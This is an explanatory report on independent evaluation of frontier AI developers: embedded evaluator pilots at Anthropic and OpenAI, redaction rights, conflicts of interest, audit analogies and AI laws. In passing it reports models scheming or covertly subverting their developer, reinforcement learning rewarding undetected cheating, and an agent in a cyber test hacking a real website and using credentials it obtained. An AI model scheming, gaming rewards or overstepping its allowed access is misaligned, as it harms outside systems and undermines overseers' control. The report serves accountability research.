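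These two points are convincing because they hold even if scheming models are rare. Apollo's other main point, that models recognise tests, is a weaker reason for embedding evaluators in a company, since an unfinished model may recognise tests too. But an embedded evaluator can look at records of ordinary internal work, where the model had less reason to think it was being tested.

Outsiders might also look for things a developer has little reason to investigate. In its July proposal for reviewing training runs, Apollo Research said that developers mainly study training to fix visible misbehaviour or problems with capability and usability. A model that schemes without harming the product might get little attention.

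How easily a developer can fix a problem also depends on its cause. If one bad dataset taught a model to deceive, the developer can remove it, but there is no single thing to remove if hundreds of training environments each rewarded deception slightly. Apollo worries that teams under pressure to finish a model will decide too quickly that a problem was easy and that they have fixed it. This seems plausible, though Apollo has a commercial interest here too.

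### METR's six staff at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for every leading developer to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes his description of their job, which would be to verify that a company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He said Anthropic would give evaluators this access immediately, whatever its competitors did.

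About a month later, on 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six-person team company equipment and a place to work. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as the company's own risk-assessment team.

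Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to the safety of its models, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. So it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

The access is close to what Amodei pledged. The company's own risk assessors are a good standard for comparison, since METR will have to judge conclusions like theirs. But the job he described is a lot for six people. Reviewing a risk report is a limited task, but checking whether a company keeps its safety commitments day to day could occupy a much larger team.

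Gyges had argued in September, before the arrangement began, that METR had too few staff for the role and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. The comparison with banks fails on this point, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, while METR's access depends on Anthropic's agreement.

METR's study of research speed, published three weeks after the announcement, is an encouraging sign of what deep access can produce. But METR had started work on it in August, so it isn't a clean test of the new arrangement.

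### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal company systems.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, including Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. The table combines the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* with those quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

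| Organisation | What it will examine | Time and access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitoring later | Relevant checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records for that run |
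| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Analysis of model internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. This part of training is the most likely to teach a model to cheat, because an undetected cheat earns the same reward as an honest solution. METR will set its own priorities for studying the run, within the access OpenAI has agreed to. This study may be the most valuable part of the programme for anyone worried about how models learn to misbehave.

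The work also takes far more time than a release test allows. If Apollo's six people work full-time for four months, they will put in roughly 500 person-days. Apollo's test of GPT-6 Astra lasted three days.

The programme still falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Its staff can request more access as they work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers should at least be able to see where the limits were.

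Evaluators' conversations with staff are also limited. NPR reports that Apollo can freely talk only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. None has access to the company's internal Slack.

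Direct access to employees matters because outsiders often don't know what to ask for. Von Arx said employees "help you find your blind spots". An engineer might mention over lunch that a monitor was off for a week, which no evaluator would have thought to ask about. The engineer is less likely to mention it if the evaluator has to arrange the conversation through the company.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said evaluators could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it had chosen because they were important for checking its main safety claims.

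That is a reasonable defence of the programme, but not of the claim that it fulfils the pledge. Limited access can be enough to check a claim agreed on beforehand, but an employee can also stumble on a problem that nobody had thought to include. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI may still meet it, since the company and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

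Embedded work won't replace testing before release. Apollo's pilot should run until about March 2027, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within three months of each other in 2026. At that pace, OpenAI could release another model or two before Apollo finishes.

### Security, secrets and cost

Developers have good reasons to limit outsiders' access. A dishonest evaluator could use an unfiltered model for a cyberattack. Leaked details of how to get round a safety filter would be valuable to criminals, and token probabilities can reveal facts about a model's design. Charnock and colleagues consider a leak by an evaluator unlikely. They recommend keeping the model on the developer's servers, recording what evaluators do, and giving them temporary accounts with access only to what they need.

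Accidents may be a bigger worry than theft. OpenAI describes a cyber test in which an outside evaluator told models to attack a simulated target and told them they had no internet access. The test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, the target's invented name happened to match a real domain, and a model broke into the real website. The security firm Irregular investigated and found that the model had also obtained and used credentials for the site.

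Together with UK AISI's incident in July, this is a strong argument for strict controls on outside testing. It is a weaker argument against embedded evaluators, who can run their tests on the developer's own systems. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed that those systems are not necessarily safe either.

Trade secrets are harder to protect, and some kinds are much harder than others. Apollo distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from ideas that someone can explain in a sentence or two. A developer can protect the data by limiting how much leaves its computers, but that doesn't protect a training method that an evaluator can remember.

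The concern that evaluators could leak confidential information is more serious now that METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Even an honest evaluator might reveal one company's methods by asking the other a question that only makes sense to someone who knows them. Non-disclosure agreements are the usual protection, and financial auditors and chip manufacturers manage similar conflicts between clients. METR could also assign different people to each company, but it would then need more staff.

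Apollo Research suggests starting with less sensitive material. A developer could share only the training data used between two checkpoints that behave very differently, or let outsiders practise on an old training run. The evaluator could also write instructions for an AI grader, which the developer would run on its own data and send back the scores. The evaluator would see very little raw data, but would have to trust the developer to run the grader properly. The evaluator would also struggle to improve the instructions without seeing the cases the grader got wrong.

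Longer testing also takes up developers' time, because their staff have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise the evaluators. If a developer held a finished model for 20 business days, it would lose four weeks of sales while its competitors kept improving. At the rate METR measured in November, the longest time horizons grow by about a fifth in four weeks. Assessing a training run as it happens avoids that delay, but evaluators still can't test the final model until it is finished.

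There is also a shortage of people who could do the work. Evaluators can't learn to investigate how a leading model was trained without access to one, and developers are reluctant to give access to people who have never done such an investigation. The pilots of autumn 2026 may be most useful for giving evaluators this experience, even if the first reports are modest.

### Access is not evidence

An evaluator can see a great deal and still establish very little, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. If OpenAI gave an evaluator a million transcripts of its agents at work, the evaluator might read 1,000 chosen at random and find no misbehaviour. At 95% confidence, up to about 3,000 transcripts in the full set could still be bad. A report that mentioned only the access to a million transcripts would sound much more reassuring than it should.

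EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, commented on the METR arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Embedded evaluation is weakest on repeatability. People outside OpenAI can't repeat an analysis of its internal training records unless OpenAI gives them access, while anyone with enough money can repeat most of Epoch AI's benchmark runs on a public model.

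Deciding in advance which claim to test can make access more useful. OpenAI has written that the most useful evaluation reports state which claim the test was designed to examine. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. It adds that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

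Apollo's pilot follows this approach and will try to check four claims. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which a single clear transcript of an attempt would disprove. Another is that training did not give models an incentive for subversion. Apollo would find that much harder to settle, because the incentive could be spread across many training environments that each look harmless alone.

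## How independent the evaluators are

Apollo's pilot can settle its four claims for the public only if Apollo can publish what it finds. Even an evaluator with excellent access may withhold findings because it needs a developer's money or goodwill, and its contract may let the developer cut parts of the report.

The table compares the four organisations on who funds them, whether developers give them money or computing credits, what other ties they have to developers, who controls publication, and who can end the arrangement.

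| | METR | Apollo Research | Epoch AI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main funders | Donors, including UK AISI | Clients and investors | Donors and commissions | British government |
| Money or credits from developers | No money, but many free tokens | Asks for market-rate fees | OpenAI paid for FrontierMath | Early access to models, by agreement |
| Other ties | Friendships, a shared research centre, a recent hire from Anthropic | Removes staff with a financial interest from an evaluation | OpenAI has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath | Partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft |
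| Control of publication | Developers can usually redact | Results often appear in the developer's own system card | Epoch AI, for models on public sale | Publishes its own reports |
| Who can end it | The developer | The developer | Nobody easily, for models on public sale | The developer or the British government |

Epoch AI has the most freedom to publish. It needs no special agreement to test a commercially available model, and if the developer closed Epoch's account, someone else could run the same benchmark. Its worst lapse was initially failing to disclose that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath.

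UK AISI needs developers' cooperation, though not their money. It is also part of a government that may want good relations with American AI companies. In September, the White House reportedly got two of those companies to withhold new models from UK AISI.

### Money and free tokens

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made or directed by employees of leading developers. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it can pay its staff without money from developers.

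METR uses a lot of free tokens from developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for its study of research speed at Anthropic but used free Anthropic tokens, mostly to analyse data.

Free tokens are a smaller conflict of interest than cash because METR could buy tokens itself. Its usual evaluation takes 1,368 runs (228 tasks, six times each), which would cost about $27,000 at $20 per run. METR also uses free tokens for research and engineering, which could cost much more. Developers have more influence over METR through access to unreleased models and internal records, which METR can't buy with donations.

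The ban on donations that METR states on its website covers current employees. Former employees and shareholders could also gain from a favourable review.

METR has a different conflict of interest with UK AISI, which is one of its funders. If METR reviews AISI's July incident, as AISI intends, it will be investigating a funder. METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflicts it can't remove, and this would be an obvious one to include.

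Apollo Research thinks developers should pay for evaluations. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that the company generally asks for a fair market price because it wants evaluation to become an established industry. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the result, as well as other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. These rules remove the most direct incentives to favour a developer, though a paid evaluator will still usually want to be hired again.

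Anthropic uses both models. It has written that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's embedded team meets the financial condition but arguably not the operational one, because it works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment.

Anthropic pays its other embedded evaluator, Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client's fee, unlike most specialist evaluators. Anthropic set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including through funding.

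### Redaction rights

A redaction right is a developer's contractual power to remove information from an evaluator's report before publication. Developers can legitimately use it to protect secrets, and they would probably share fewer of them without it. But they could also use it to remove an embarrassing finding.

METR's terms varied a good deal during 2026:

| METR report | What developers could do | What METR said happened |
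|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report (May) | Redact their own non-public information, or withdraw, but not veto the report | Companies removed some supporting details |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | OpenAI had to approve the post | No changes to conclusions or tone |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment argument (October) | Anthropic could redact or veto | No redactions and no changed conclusions |
| Study of research speed at Anthropic (November) | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

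METR wrote its post on GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential material and would not judge METR's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR was free to publish anything that relied only on public information.

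METR says OpenAI did not abuse this power. But an informal understanding gives the least protection when the results are bad and the company most wants to block their publication. The same is true of the October review, since Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic had a full veto over it. When a developer has a veto, readers see only the reports it has allowed, so a series of unaltered reports is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks.

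METR now puts a redaction summary at the top of its reports. For both of its November reports on Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

METR used that right in the study of research speed. It could still state its main conclusions about risk freely. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

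Readers can tell from the disclosure how much they are taking on trust, but not what the missing evidence suggests. METR wrote that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain. A second opinion would be especially useful on evidence this ambiguous.

Redactions in a developer's own report are less of a problem if an outsider has read the full text. METR (2025) saw the redacted and unredacted versions of Anthropic's first sabotage report and found the redactions justified on balance. METR also read the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered the redactions. In November the redactions were in METR's own report, and Anthropic would not let a parliamentary committee read the text it had removed.

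Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White refused to supply the unredacted report but accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

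Anthropic has a good reason not to publish the missing evidence. If that evidence explains how the company roughly doubled its rate of progress, competitors could use it to do the same, and faster AI research is the risk METR was studying. This is a much weaker reason not to let a committee or a second evaluator read the evidence in confidence, although each extra reader makes a leak somewhat more likely.

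Anthropic's terms for METR's embedded team are better in one respect. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic cannot veto findings and can require redactions only within categories defined in advance. However, Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of those categories.

OpenAI can limit the outsiders embedded there at an earlier stage, by refusing them access. A refusal can do more harm than a redaction, because an evaluator has at least seen the evidence a developer redacts and can take it into account. Transluce's plan to publish any refusals is therefore at least as useful as a redaction summary.

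METR also limits what its staff can say. Under the confidentiality policy it described in February 2026, staff must rely only on public information when they comment on a developer. Except in official communications, they should also avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company has anything close to a certain ability. New staff practise by answering mock questions. These rules help persuade developers to share secrets, but they also leave METR's official reports as almost the only way for the public to learn of anything worrying its staff find. This makes redaction rights over those reports more important.

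### Staying on good terms

METR has been unusually frank about how its relationships with companies affected the Frontier Risk Report. It wrote that its work depends on strong working relationships with developers, and that this influenced the project's design. One result was that companies could withdraw without anyone announcing it.

The relationships also affected smaller decisions. METR set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and mentioned them in the report only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little to do with its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

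Leaving out a claim that is hard to defend is ordinary caution, provided METR held flattering claims to the same standard. The decision to avoid comparisons is harder to justify. If one company's agents were much more likely than another's to start a rogue deployment, the public and regulators would want to know which company.

METR stands by its conclusions, and the terms were better than earlier ones. The public report did not require the companies' approval. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits and additions in response to their comments.

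One reader commented under the post, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That was probably true in May, but it may be less true of Anthropic now, because the company has advertised METR's presence in its offices and would look bad if it asked the team to leave.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. On 1 October, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the researchers were accused of sharing the information with an outside AI safety organisation.

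The three safety researchers OpenAI fired were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and METR published a detailed report in late August. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. He said that "talking to METR" was his job and that he got no further details.

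Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems. In a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The researchers also warned in the letter that the dismissals had made staff less willing to speak freely about safety, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside monitors.

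OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what they had shared.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. Both could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an investigation. Either way, an employee who has heard that a colleague lost his job over his dealings with METR will probably tell evaluators less, or clear every answer with a lawyer first. A developer could reduce employees' fear of speaking by giving them written permission that lists what they may tell an evaluator.

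### The case against METR

Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to check it. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also disclosed that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that accountants would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing, and thinks METR would probably have to step aside by that standard.

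Even if METR's staff are entirely honest, they may like the people they are assessing and need their help with the next project, so they may give them the benefit of the doubt when a judgement is close. METR's account of the Frontier Risk Report describes several such judgements.

Gyges also writes that presenting METR as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to evade oversight and sabotage it in general. That is a harsh reading of Anthropic's motives, but whatever those motives are, legislators who believe that METR does the work of a bank supervisor may see less need to create a real supervisor for AI companies.

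Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too closely tied to leading developers. Critics have also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been concerned about dangerous AI.

Curi gives two examples of personal ties. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR.

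Friendships with developers might make METR too lenient, while a prior belief that AI is dangerous might make it too alarmist. There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out, because an evaluator could exaggerate the danger of AI in general and still be too generous to a developer where its staff have friends.

A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation finished. METR has also said it takes no funding from the leading developers. AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from leading developers are well suited to evaluating models. This is true and explains why the conflicts exist, but they remain.

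METR's published work suggests that it does not put pleasing Anthropic first. In November, METR wrote that Anthropic could have described its research speed-up more informatively, and that the company had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold by July.

That does not answer the objection that METR has no authority of its own. METR largely accepts this objection, writing in the Frontier Risk Report that the project "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Anthropic's defence is that some safety evidence is too sensitive to publish, so without evaluators who have deep access, outsiders would probably see even less.

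Some of the proposed replacements also have conflicts of interest. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, but competitors have reasons to find fault and to look for secrets. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients, so it has the same conflict as any other paid evaluator.

### Evidence that readers can judge for themselves

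An evaluator's independence matters less if readers can see its evidence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists would still have to trust that METR was not lying, but they would not have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

Cotra, again writing personally, thinks this would also expose bad evaluators. If a team investigates a company and reports only a general verdict, nobody else can tell whether it investigated well. If evaluators normally explain their evidence and methods, it becomes easier to see which are competent and harder for a developer to get away with choosing a friendly one.

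Public evidence would also help developers, who learn about each other's safety work mainly from publications because it is legally and socially difficult to share detailed information privately with competitors. It could also let scientists outside the industry contribute more. These scientists stand to lose as much as anyone from a catastrophe but would gain much less than developers' employees from faster progress.

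Cotra cites METR's Hugging Face report as an example that came fairly close to this ideal. It has an appendix on methods, though METR did not share its prompts or code. METR's study of research speed, published six weeks after Cotra's essay, fell much further short. METR explained clearly what was missing, but readers could not judge the missing evidence for themselves.

Publishing evidence therefore helps most with questions that don't involve a developer's most valuable secrets, such as whether an agent broke into a server or how often a model lied in a test. It helps less with questions about how fast a company's research is progressing, because that evidence may be commercially valuable.

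### How financial auditors do it

Companies pay their financial auditors too, so payment alone doesn't make an evaluator useless. But financial auditing has detailed rules about conflicts of interest, and auditors have legal protections that METR lacks.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission bars people who work on an audit, and their spouses, from owning shares in the client, and it bans fees that depend on the audit's result. It also considers an auditor's independence compromised if a team member's close relative sits on the client's board. A similar rule for AI evaluators would keep the investigator married to Christiano off future OpenAI work, if the board of OpenAI's foundation counted. It would not automatically discredit an investigation that ended before he joined the board.

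The SEC's specific bans concern money, jobs and family. Friendships and a shared research centre would not break them, although the SEC also applies a general test of whether a reasonable investor would consider the auditor impartial. A firm can often solve a personal conflict by reassigning someone. METR could do this too, but less easily than a large accounting firm. Its website lists about 25 technical staff, and six METR employees are already embedded at Anthropic.

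Rules about dependence on one client would be a bigger obstacle for paid evaluators. Under the international ethics code for accountants, a firm must take extra precautions if a publicly important client pays more than 15% of its fees for two years in a row. After five years, the firm normally has to resign. An evaluator that earned all its income equally from six developers would get about 17% from each, which is above the 15% threshold. Because there are so few leading developers, evaluators would need other customers or the pooled funding that Anthropic says it would prefer.

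Many of the American rules date from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2000, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from auditing the company and $27 million from other work for it. The act banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. That ban is relevant to consulting firms such as Accenture, and to Apollo, which sells monitoring tools as well as evaluations.

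Auditors also have more power than METR because the law requires public companies to have an audit. A company can dismiss its auditor, but it must announce this within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over its accounts. The auditor can then respond publicly. The company also can't edit the auditor's opinion, which shareholders read in the annual report.

Like METR, financial auditors see confidential records that they can't publish. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act deals with this by having an outside body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspect auditors' files. An inspector with similar powers over AI evaluations could read the evidence that Anthropic redacted in November and report whether it supports METR's estimate, without publishing any of it.

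## What laws, standards and pledges require

American law requires outside audits of public companies' accounts, but nothing comparable yet for AI models. Illinois will be the first state to require annual outside audits of AI developers, starting in 2028. The European Union already expects outside evaluation under a voluntary code of practice. Nearly all of these rules concern catastrophic risks, so a developer that exaggerates its model's mathematics score faces more legal risk from older laws against misleading customers and investors.

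### The European code

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since August 2025. It has extra rules for models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must reduce the risks from these models and evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. The act does not require developers to use outside testers.

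The European Commission (2025) offers the code of practice as a guide to complying with the EU AI Act, though following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the act, but it has to show its compliance in another way.

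The drafters of the EU's code of practice kept the duty to use external evaluators despite earlier talk of removing it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

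The exception for similar models could reward weak testing, because similarity depends partly on benchmark scores. A developer that puts little effort into elicitation may find it easier to argue that its new model is no more dangerous than an old one. The other exception might apply often, because so few organisations can do this work. To use it, the developer must start looking for evaluators early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days.

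The code's guideline, which miclchen quotes, is 20 business days or more for most evaluations. A shorter test does not automatically breach the code, and most disclosed tests have been shorter.

Once a model is on the market, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to it. They can't block these evaluators from publishing, or delay them by more than 30 business days, unless publication would materially increase the risk. METR lacked this protection when it reviewed Anthropic's misalignment argument in October 2026, because Anthropic could veto the review. Signatories also can't train on these evaluators' test questions without permission. A benchmark like FrontierMath needs the same protection, but the code covers only work on systemic risk.

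Before release, the developer must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model, including any external evaluations (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*). The public may get only a summary.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaches the act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can demand documents and fine a developer for misleading answers. It can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. On paper, this makes it much more powerful than UK AISI.

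The act covers advertised capabilities only indirectly, by requiring developers to explain their models' capabilities and limitations to businesses that build products on them. No outsider has to check the explanation, and it doesn't have to include a score like the 25% that OpenAI announced for o3 in a livestream.

### Three American states

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect a year later. The most demanding parts of all three apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

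| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual audit of compliance |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

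Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have effectively set a national standard, because leading developers will operate in all of them.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used no third-party evaluators can comply by saying so. Large developers must also send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, which gives officials some information about models that outsiders can't test.

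SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

SB 53 would apply if a developer said its model couldn't help anyone make a biological weapon, although its own tests showed that it could. The law would not apply if the developer advertised a score of 25% on FrontierMath for a product that scored 10%.

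The ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, so it is unlikely to affect close judgements. Anthropic's August statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research would probably be exempt even if it counted as a statement about catastrophic risk, because it matched the company's central estimate.

The law lets developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents they publish. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for it allows, and keep the full version for five years. This is similar to METR's redaction summaries, except that the law doesn't require an independent reader to see the full text.

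SB 53 protects certain safety staff who tell the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company about serious dangers. This protection does not cover staff who take the same concerns to private evaluators such as METR, which is a significant gap after the dismissals at OpenAI.

Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) suggests that the law may begin a shift from disclosure to verification.

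A compliance audit is a narrower check than METR's reviews of risk reports. A developer could pass an audit by faithfully following a framework whose tests are too easy to reveal a danger. The penalties are also small relative to a large developer's revenue. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would face a maximum fine of $1.5 billion in the EU and $3 million in Illinois.

### Federal testing and the White House accord

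In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on testing AI models before release. Under the order, developers can give national security agencies access to their most cyber-capable models up to 30 days before launch. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that participation is voluntary and that the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

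The order has been less voluntary in practice. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls this a de facto licensing system, which seems fair, since a developer that has seen a competitor lose its best models for almost three weeks has a strong reason to cooperate.

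The public learns very little from this testing. In November, The Information reported that officials would not explain how the framework worked (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). A government may have good reasons to keep a cyber test secret, but customers can't use a secret result to decide whether to believe a system card.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI, does include a pledge on outside evaluators. Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

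1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the response.

The accord created no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

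Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, initially had no deadlines. In December the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the 31st, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They have until 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline, to put minimum internal standards for their controls in place. There is no deadline for completing an audit.

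The accord also does not define what qualifications auditors need, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. A company could hire a firm that had helped design the controls and exclude the biggest risks from the audit. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from accreditation rules, but the criticism is right. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators on their premises and may be able to meet the December deadline without hiring anyone new.

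An auditor under the accord would examine a developer's controls rather than verify its claims. The auditor might confirm that the developer runs a bioweapons test before every release without running the test itself. Benchmark scores in a launch announcement are outside the auditor's remit.

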